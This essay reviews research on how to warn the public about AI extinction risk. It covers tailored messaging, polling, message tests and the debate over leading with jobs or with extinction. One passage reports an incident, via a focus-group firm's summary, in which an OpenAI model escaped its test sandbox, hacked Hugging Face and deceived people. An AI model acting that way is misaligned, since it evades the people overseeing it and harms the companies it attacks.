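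Latinos and union members did not clearly prefer the promise aimed at them, though each group made up only about 7% of the sample, so the estimates are rough. Born-again Christians did, and were over 20 points more likely to support a Republican if he promised to work for religious conservatives instead of the middle class. Hersh and Schaffner's estimates imply that this promise gained the Republican about 23 points among born-again Christians and cost him about 30 points among everyone else. It would gain him support overall only if fewer than about 43% of the people who heard it were outside that group, and 68% of the national sample were. A candidate could therefore gain support by making the promise in a letter to evangelical churches, but would lose a lot of support by repeating it on national television.

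In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Hersh and Schaffner (2013) concluded from several such experiments that voters rarely preferred the targeted appeal, and that people outside the target group punished candidates enough to cancel the gains from targeting.

Those voters may have concluded only that Williams would put other people first, not that he was manipulative. The same concern could explain a result from Flores and Coppock (2018), who compared Spanish-language advertisements for candidates with identical English ones. According to Druckman, the Spanish versions raised support among bilingual people and lowered it among those who spoke only English. Druckman also describes a 2019 study by Ostfeld, in which White Democrats became less supportive of the party after learning about its outreach to Latinos. Learning about outreach is closer to discovering a campaign's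 strategy, but this study too involves a party courting one group of voters.

A warning that AI could kill everyone doesn't favour one group over another. A churchgoer who overhears the version for unions, a message that workers never got a vote on the risk, has little reason to feel left out. They have more reason to object if the union version promises to protect jobs while the version for employers promises cheaper labour.

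### Messages designed to win conservatives' trust

Tailoring can also fail to earn trust when there is no sign that anyone has noticed it. In *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens tested five short messages on American conservatives, but the messages did not raise their trust in scientists. One message, as worded in the paper's supplement, praised scientists for helping to "conserve the order of the communities we love", and another described their contribution to jobs and the economy. The others reported that most conservatives had confidence in scientists, that respected conservatives such as Henry Kissinger had relied on them, and that about 400,000 conservatives worked as scientists in the US. All five were factual, and 201 moderates and conservatives in a pilot study rated them as believable and suited to a conservative outlook.

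In the main study, 7,800 participants rated their trust in scientists from 35 professions (University of Amsterdam, *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science*, 2025). Only conservatives read the messages, and Rutjens concluded from the messages' failure that the distrust was deep-rooted. It was not very severe, however. The most conservative participants gave scientists an average of 4.93 out of 7, compared with 5.75 among the most liberal (Dolan, *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States*, 2025).

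The messages may have failed because readers felt that someone was trying to win them over, or because a few sentences can't change an opinion formed over many years. Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues (2025), in *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA*, report that other gaps in trust have lasted for 50 years. Women, Black people, and rural, religious and poorer Americans trust scientists less than their counterparts do, and are also less represented among scientists. If people mainly trust professions that include people like them, rewording a message can't change much.

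### Comparing two versions

Researchers have tested labels on single advertisements and promises that reached the wrong voters, but campaigners worry about people discovering that one speaker has sent two versions of the same message. People can learn from a targeting label that the speaker knows their age or income, but seeing both versions shows them whether the speaker believes what they say. Carrella and colleagues point out that targeting lets a party make different promises on the same issue to different voters, so some must be insincere. Opponents can't challenge these promises because only the recipients see them.

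A follow-up experiment on how seeing somebody else's version of a warning affects trust would need three groups. The first would see only a label saying that the warning was tailored to them. The second would see a version that makes the same claim but appeals to different values, and the third would see a version that makes a different claim, such as a different date for the danger. If trust fell only in the third group, speakers could change their emphasis without worrying that people would find out. If it fell in both the second and third groups, even honest tailoring would carry a risk.

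### When tailoring stops paying

A campaigner has to decide before anyone runs that experiment. Suppose that tailoring gains G points of support on average, compared with the best message for everyone, and that each person who discovers it then takes away C points. If a share d of the audience finds out, the average result is

G − dC

Tailoring has no net benefit once d, the share of the audience who find out, reaches G / C, the gain from tailoring divided by the loss from discovery. With invented numbers, if tailoring gains 1 point and discovery loses 5 points, the net benefit is gone once 20% of the audience find out.

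Usually either almost nobody finds out that a message was tailored, or a journalist publishes both versions and many people do. If such a story has a 30% chance of appearing and would reach half the audience, the expected share who find out is 15%. On average, tailoring still does better than sending everyone the same message, by 1 − (0.15 × 5) = 0.25 points. But if the story appears, tailoring does 1.5 points worse.

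The risk grows with repetition. If each of five mailings has a 10% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 41%. If half the audience would hear about an exposure, just over 20% of the audience can be expected to hear about one. If the effect of each mailing also fades before the next arrives, the gain never rises above 1 point, and the campaigner should have sent everyone the same message.

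The answer depends most on G, the gain from tailoring, which campaigners can easily overestimate if they compare a tailored message with no message. Tappin and colleagues found that tailoring beat the best general message on single issues but not on several issues at once, and most of the experiments with AI-written messages found no gain over it either. If G is zero, any harm from discovery makes tailoring a mistake.

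A campaigner can also remove the uncertainty about d by publishing every version on one web page. Anyone could then compare the union version with the church version, so d would be close to 100%. Tailoring would help only if C were smaller than G, which would rule out any version the campaigner couldn't defend in front of both audiences.

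## Which warnings about AI persuade which audiences?

There is little sign so far that different audiences need different warnings about AI. Most Americans in both parties already worry about AI, although liberals now fear extinction from it more than conservatives do. Researchers have hardly begun to test which warnings change people's minds. In the only randomised test described here, a frightening article about AI catastrophe raised people's sense of danger most, even though readers found it less credible than gentler articles.

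### How many people fear a catastrophe

In September 2026 the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. It found that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63% (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

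The number of people who appear worried about AI depends heavily on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Someone who puts the chance at 5% can truthfully say that extinction is unlikely and that they are very concerned about it. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since Quinnipiac polled after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents.

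Believing in the danger doesn't seem to make people treat it as a priority. In Jain's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as one of their top two issues, and about 2% thought it likely and did name AI. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did.

General worry about AI was already high by 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (August 2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023 and up from 37% in 2021. Concern kept rising among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Pew did not ask about extinction in this survey, but 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

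Among Americans who fear that AI will harm humanity, Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to cause that harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents causing it on their own. Warnings about loss of control therefore address the less common of the two fears, but many people still share it. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

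### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Until recently, concern about AI wasn't a partisan issue. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1*, from July 2026, 84% to 87% of Republicans, Democrats and Independents saw at least some risk to society from AI.

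Questions like these can hide differences in how worried people are, because someone who is slightly uneasy counts the same as someone who is terrified. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in September.

Liberals have also become more worried than conservatives that AI could end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. President Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction, which may have made some liberals readier to believe them, but YouGov's figures can't show why opinions changed.

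The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Its results, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), show how much the gap between the parties depends on the subject.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the country over the next ten years | 41% | 36% |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | 66% | 57% |
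| AI will be bad for jobs | 66% | 50% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% |

In a sample this size, chance could produce a gap of about seven points, so the parties may not differ on whether AI will be bad for the country. They do differ on regulation, although most Republicans want more of it. Both parties are also moving the same way on some questions. For example, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans between the spring and summer surveys.

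Politico's poll shows a similar pattern. In it, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and equal shares of the two groups thought this was almost certain to happen. Harris voters preferred pausing AI development to continuing it by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters preferred a pause by only 44% to 40%.

Republicans and Democrats are beginning to divide over how serious the danger from AI is and what to do about it, but the division is small next to their 56-point gap on climate policy. So far, few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

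### Who has tested the warnings

Polls show what people already think. Four studies examined which warnings might change their minds. Philip Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risk, asked Americans to choose between messages. The research firm Engagious played scripts to focus groups. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at a talk by Soares. A master's student at Oxford ran an experiment with three articles.

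| Test | Who ran it | Compared with people who saw no warning? | Measured trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between messages | Advocates | No | No |
| Focus groups | Research firm, with a script for regulation | No | None reported |
| Talk at Harvard | Host and speaker | No | No |
| Three articles | Student | Yes, at random | Only the article's credibility |

Even the student's experiment did not follow people long enough to find out whether they would believe the same speaker next time.

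### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. When asked about AI directly, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Yet people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) infer that most people care about AI mainly as one part of a system that already makes their lives harder.

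They then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and human extinction. They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question shows a person four of the messages, chosen at random, and asks which is the most compelling and which is the least. Each person answered 15 questions. The simplest way to score a message is

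score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Every participant saw 60 messages, counting repeats, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. If people picked a message as most compelling 1,100 times and as least compelling 750 times, it would score (1,100 − 750) / 3,500, or 0.1. A message that people picked equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

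MaxDiff is good at separating messages that people like from messages they like slightly less. When people rate messages one at a time, they often give them all high marks.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children scored about the same, so the theme seemed to work regardless of wording. Messages about weapons did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, because these topics will get people to sign petitions and contact politicians.

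The ranking can't show whether a message raised or lowered support, because the scores are relative and everyone in the test saw a message. Even if all 18 messages had backfired, one of them would still have ranked first. A useful message could also score badly. Suppose the message about jobs would raise support for regulation by 5 points and the one about extinction would raise it by 4. Almost everyone might still pick jobs as the more compelling, and extinction would get a negative score despite being nearly as useful.

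The participants also rated how compelling the messages were, and people are not always good judges of what changes their minds. Research has shown, for example, that climate messages about scientific consensus can irritate people and still persuade them. Readers might likewise call an extinction message the least compelling because it is unpleasant, even if it makes them worry.

A forced choice can also make a theme look unpopular when it has only come second. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, people rated each goal separately, and about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. The list of themes can also leave out a common concern. Annenberg found that more people expected AI to harm privacy (69%) than children's safety online (61%) or jobs (58%), but privacy was not one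 of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested only three messages about extinction, and a better-written one might have done better. A single message can change the result for a whole theme. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero.

Their own focus groups give reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would lead people to act. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Whether a campaigner who fears extinction can honestly lead with jobs is a separate question, but it would matter less if the jobs message didn't work.

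Trippenbach and colleagues also theorize that warnings about extinction do badly because people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Much of this theory rests on research about other subjects. The researchers add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after experts published their 2023 statement, but searches for "AI regulation" rose when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

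In late 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about extinction was growing. A year later, YouGov found that it had grown by 19 points among liberals, which weakens part of Trippenbach and colleagues' case. Jain's finding that few voters rank AI among their top issues fits that case better.

### A real incident and the word of company leaders

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) tested complete arguments instead of single sentences. In July and August 2026, conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial up or down as they listened to scripts, which showed the researchers which passages appealed to them.

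In July the script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI company leaders meant their warnings, while 26% thought they were marketing their products.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the company leaders with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both sides. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. A danger that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed real to them.

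According to Engagious' summary of the incident, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", a closed-off testing environment, then hacked others and engaged in deception. The full extent became known between the two rounds of focus groups, so sometime between 29 July and 13 August 2026. On 16 September, The Express Tribune reported in a headline that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main hack.

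Engagious does not say what the model took, whom it deceived or what its operators had asked it to do. These details matter because a model that breaks into a company after being told not to is stronger evidence of loss of control than one that breaks in because a careless tester told it to attack anything it could reach. Speakers should check the story against OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts before telling it, because listeners who later find an exaggeration may doubt their other claims.

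The focus groups also can't show that the incident caused the change, because Engagious made other changes to the script at the same time that might have helped. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think was true of themselves, with an argument that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious doesn't give group sizes or report any follow-up to see whether people were still worried a week later.

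Still, the result fits the theory that Trippenbach and colleagues use to explain why warnings about extinction do badly. They note that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved the public, while warnings about AI have not. They attribute the difference to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and remembering the Second World War. The Hugging Face incident is much smaller, but it also gives people a real event to compare with the one they are asked to imagine. It has an advantage over jobs as a way into the subject, because an AI system that escapes its test environment and hacks a company is a small example of losing control of AI, so a speaker can mention it without changing the topic.

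The focus groups also suggest that people may not need to believe in a catastrophe to support rules meant to prevent one. In July, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis.

### Fear, hope and credibility

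Of these tests, only the student's experiment can show what effect a warning had. Johanna, who posted a summary of the dissertation online, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, because people misused it or because it got out of control. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and ended with hope.

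Participants then rated the risk of an AI catastrophe, including extinction, on scales from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. The share who gave extinction the highest rating rose from 2% in the control group to 9% among readers of the fear article, or from about 6 people to about 27 if the groups were of equal size.

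The fear article also cut the share of readers who gave the lowest rating to a third of the control group's. This counts somewhat against the theory that people shut out warnings about death, and it differs from the 2011 experiments in which dire climate messages made believers in a just world more sceptical. Some individual readers may have become more sceptical, but sceptics as a group did not. Extinction may have done so much better here than in a MaxDiff test because an article has room to explain how a catastrophe could happen and a slogan doesn't.

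But readers found the fear article less credible than the others, and Johanna's analysis suggests that this weakened its effect on perceived risk. The fear it aroused still raised people's ratings by more than the loss of credibility lowered them. In the nuclear power experiment by Kerr and colleagues, the more persuasive text was also less trusted. A speaker who looked only at the fear article's effect on opinion would miss that some of its readers had become warier.

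The analysis of causes is less reliable than the comparison between articles. Johanna assigned the articles at random but not the readers' feelings, so people who found an article credible may have been those who already feared AI. The study also used only one article of each kind, so the fear article might have seemed less credible because of a particular claim in it, not because of its tone.

The most persuasive article depended on the policy. Readers of all three articles were more favourable than the control group towards a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hope article did slightly better than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. People were more likely to support the agency if they thought that regulation would work, and the hope article gave them more reason to think so. The fear article did best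 at building support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want a pause.

The climate research led to similar advice, because the danger there was leaving an audience with no way out. A speaker who wants rules should probably spend some time explaining what the rules would do, but one who wants development to stop may lose support by sounding too encouraging about the alternatives.

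Readers of the fear article and the hope article were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they intended to look for more information or start a conversation about the risks.

Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that some statistical choices were hard to make. The study also borrowed its policy questions from 2023 polls. People who have since heard company leaders call for a slowdown may react differently to the same articles.

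### People who chose to come

The Harvard survey tested the bluntest warning. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trippenbach and colleagues had singled out the book's title as a message that most people would probably dismiss. Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

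Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because participants chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Most participants (61%) chose the same range both times, 33% went up and 7% went down.

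Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised it. None of the ten self-described experts raised it, and two lowered it. The groups had started from similar estimates, so the difference was not just due to some people having more room to rise. Similarly, researchers studying GM food found that information seemed to work better on people who had not yet taken sides.

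Nobody surveyed a similar audience that heard a different talk or no talk. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel obliged to give the answer the speaker wants, even anonymously. Only 89 of the roughly 180 people who came filled in both surveys, and some of the others may have skipped the second one because the talk had annoyed them.

The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. Their average estimate of the danger was already about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although the researchers, unlike the audience, weren't asked to assume that companies would go unimpeded. People who choose to attend a talk predicting human extinction are unlikely to be put off by that message. The audience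 survey shows that an uncompromising warning need not drive away people who are already interested, but it is little evidence of how others would react.

### Do different audiences need different warnings?

The Seismic Foundation went further than anyone else in dividing the public by its opinions of AI. In the five-country survey, people placed themselves on 15 scales, each running between two opposite statements. Trippenbach and colleagues combined answers that tended to go together into a smaller number of measures, a technique called principal component analysis. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a set of overlapping clouds and works out how likely each person is to belong to each one. To decide how many clouds to use, they compared versions of the model by

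BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where n is the number of people, k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and L measures how well it fits. A lower score is better, so every extra cloud has to improve the fit enough to justify its cost. This gave them 20 segments, and they picked out five whose members were more concerned about AI, or more exposed to it at work, and also more likely to take civic action. They recommend two in particular, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians".

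This may be a sensible way to find people who will come to a meeting, but, like Global Warming's Six Americas, it doesn't show that they need a separate message.

The message test suggests that a single message could work for most people. Messages about jobs and children did well across the groups that Trippenbach and colleagues compared. The extinction message ranked worst or second worst in most groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Groups differed mostly in the middle of the ranking. Inequality appealed most to people aged 25 to 34, and weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

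Other researchers have found few differences between audiences that could guide tailoring. Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 concerns over AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. All the personal characteristics in its statistical model together explained only 8% of the variation in how worried people were, and only being spiritual and being a woman had much effect. Campaigners who guess what people fear from their age, sex and politics will often guess wrong, and wrong guesses are what made tailored climate messages backfire.

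Warnings about children's safety seem less likely to divide the parties than warnings about jobs. Annenberg found Democrats and Republicans 9 points apart on whether AI would harm children online and 16 points apart on whether it would harm jobs. In its spring survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI.

If any part of a warning needs adjusting for different audiences, it may be the proposed remedy. Conservatives in the Engagious groups accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the same measures, but some expected companies to ignore them or officials to enforce them badly. So a speaker could propose the same rules to both groups, spending more time with conservatives on how narrow the rules are and with liberals on who would enforce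 them.

Conservatives were also more worried about China. Some of the men feared that if the United States restrained its companies, Chinese companies would remain unrestrained, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A speaker who wants such an agreement can address that fear directly without turning a warning about losing control of AI into one about China.

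## Is it honest to lead with jobs and children when the worry is extinction?

Leading with jobs and children can be honest if the speaker cares about them and doesn't hide the fear of extinction. But campaigners have a reason to hide it, because people who compare messages about AI tend to rank those about jobs and children first and those about extinction last. Some researchers recommend starting with near-term harms to win laws that would also help prevent a catastrophe. Others reply that only a plain warning can produce laws strong enough to matter.

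### How concern about chatbots could lead to safety laws

Trippenbach and colleagues make the most detailed case for starting with near-term harms. They argue that when voters pay little attention to an issue, lobbyists and officials decide what happens, and that in the United States this currently favours the AI industry. They conclude that campaigners have to make voters care about AI, and they think extinction is the wrong subject for that.

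The case for leading with jobs and children is that people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and respond most to what touches their own lives. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but most people would guess far less, so a forecast of AI improving itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. Parents can more easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

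If news of teenage suicides makes voters demand action on chatbots, lawmakers might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protections. Regulators could later use the same powers on systems that might escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues call this pressure from voters "policy demand" and compare it with the way separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy merged into environmental policy. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise credits climate campaigners with tying immediate harms such as traffic pollution to the long-term danger of climate change.

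A British test supports Trippenbach and colleagues' view that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising voters. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab ran a randomised, preregistered trial in which 3,467 adults read about various harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur. The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index probably measures harms relative to each other, and a score of 14 may still represent some increase in willingness to act. Job losses scored far below environmental harms, so even a campaigner who wants to lead with a near-term harm might be wrong to choose jobs.

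The essay also compares two protests. About 300 people joined the largest march held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes far less effort than joining a march, and the petitioners were defending their own town, so the comparison is better evidence about local threats than about the wording of warnings.

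### The case for saying the main worry plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Nate Soares leads, takes the opposite approach. Its 2024 communications strategy aims to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI expects political bargaining to weaken most laws into ineffective compromises, and it thinks lawmakers will pass strong enough ones only if they understand that the technology could kill everyone, "including their children".

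MIRI gives three reasons for being blunt. First, many people at other organisations agree with MIRI in private but say something milder in public, so few people make the full argument. Second, audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, mild language won't motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. MIRI accepts that some people will dismiss it or stop inviting it, and hopes to keep a reputation for straight talk.

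Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky took this approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), putting their conclusion in the title. The book argues that the race to build superintelligence will kill everyone by default, but that people can still prevent this. MIRI says it wrote the book to rally decision-makers and ordinary people.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

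Soares also cites SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction, but they were not. Politicians who opposed regulation talked about competition with China and protecting established companies, and Soares took this as a sign that they had missed the point. He thinks the bill's supporters seemed "fishy" because people who believed everyone might die would have asked for much more than annual safety reports. One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both interpretations.

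Soares finds better evidence in reactions to the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified endorsement. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The drafter who disagreed with Soares was surprised by the endorsements, but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

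MIRI's claim that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them is doubtful. In the experiments on targeted advertising, many people overlooked even an explicit label. They might notice more in a conversation, where evasion is easier to spot than the careful choice of an advertisement.

Bluntness also lets sceptics see exactly what they disagree with. One reader who commented on the strategy put the chance of extinction this century below 20% and thought it premature to shut down a whole field because of informal arguments. MIRI is willing to accept such disagreement. When critics raised the possibility that its predictions would fail, a commenter speaking for MIRI wrote that "we should get penalized for it". A campaigner who talks only about jobs avoids that risk, because nobody can hold them to a prediction they haven't made publicly.

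### The dispute in 2026

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has tried talking directly about extinction with British lawmakers. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, written in February 2026 by the campaign's originator, says experts had warned the group to stick to "current issues" because politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction. ControlAI raised it anyway, briefing more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation. The originator concludes that persuading lawmakers is easy and that the hard part is getting their attention.

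A critic replied that only 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The critic looked up five of those 35 and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are also probably more sympathetic than the rest, and signing a statement is easy. The campaign shows that a politician can back a warning about extinction without embarrassment, but not that such politicians will vote for costly laws.

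ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of the US Congress and their staff. It refuses to support pauses on data centre construction because they would not deal with the risk of extinction. Opposing data centres is popular, so ControlAI is turning away potential allies to keep its message clear.

ControlAI does adapt how it reaches the public. Videos on its YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular video creator received 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ControlAI changed the messenger and the style but still warned of death, and one title in the campaign was "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

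Supporters of a broader movement think it is dangerous to frighten people without giving them anything to join. Speculating about a single violent attack, which PauseAI condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the violence might have been a foreseeable result of experts sounding the alarm before building a coalition that could turn fear into political action.

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls ControlAI's work with lawmakers crucial and objects only to using extinction to mobilise the public. Raising extinction with lawmakers but not leading with it in public campaigns fits the evidence. A lawmaker in a briefing can ask how AI could possibly kill everyone and hear the answer, but a voter scrolling past a headline can't.

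It doesn't settle what to tell voters, though. One reader of the essay rejected the arguments for extinction and would never join a movement devoted solely to it, but would gladly join one about harms people can already see. A campaign could accept this reader openly, since coalition members can want the same law for different reasons. The reader would have grounds for complaint only if the leaders hid their own reasons.

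### Do extinction stories make people forget present harms?

Campaigners on bias, misinformation and other present harms make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. If they are right, speakers would have a good reason to keep quiet about extinction even when they feared it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

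Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. Headlines about extinction raised their belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence of an increase was weaker on a ten-point scale. People considered immediate harms more likely than extinction whatever they had read.

Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady when people read about extinction. In the first experiment, those who had read about it even thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi made the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three or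 four of those would appear true by chance even if all were false. The third experiment, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 that chance could explain. One worrying result out of several is weak evidence of distraction, though these experiments don't rule it out.

Critics can reply that their main worry was institutions. A person can fear both extinction and unemployment, but a parliament has limited time and a research agency has a limited budget. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on the subject, complain that the extinction narrative already shapes policy. They cite the president of the European Commission, who repeated the 2023 warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament, and SB 1047, which referred to harms from models "not yet known to exist". AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* takes long-term risks seriously but argues that outsized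 attention to superintelligence weakens the governance of systems already in use.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, accepts this distinction. It says Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) did look at institutions and examined the critics' argument premise by premise. It found the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had not fallen and in some areas had grown alongside talk of extinction. That is reassuring, but nobody can observe whether attention to immediate harms would have grown even faster without the talk of extinction.

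Mentioning extinction is therefore unlikely to make an audience stop caring about jobs or children, so a speaker who worries about all three can mention them all.

### Would the message still work if people knew why the speaker chose it?

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a plan affecting other people's rights is wrong if it would fail once made public. Philosophers call this the publicity condition. For a warning about AI, the test is whether the message would still work if the audience knew why the speaker had chosen it.

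In *The Ethics of Scientific Communication under Uncertainty* (2014), Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer propose five principles for scientists: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about how they reached their conclusions, and a clear statement of uncertainty. They discuss a 2007 report by the UN's climate panel whose projections of sea-level rise were incomplete because scientists could not say how fast the West Antarctic ice sheet might break up. Each published number was defensible, but readers could still underestimate the danger.

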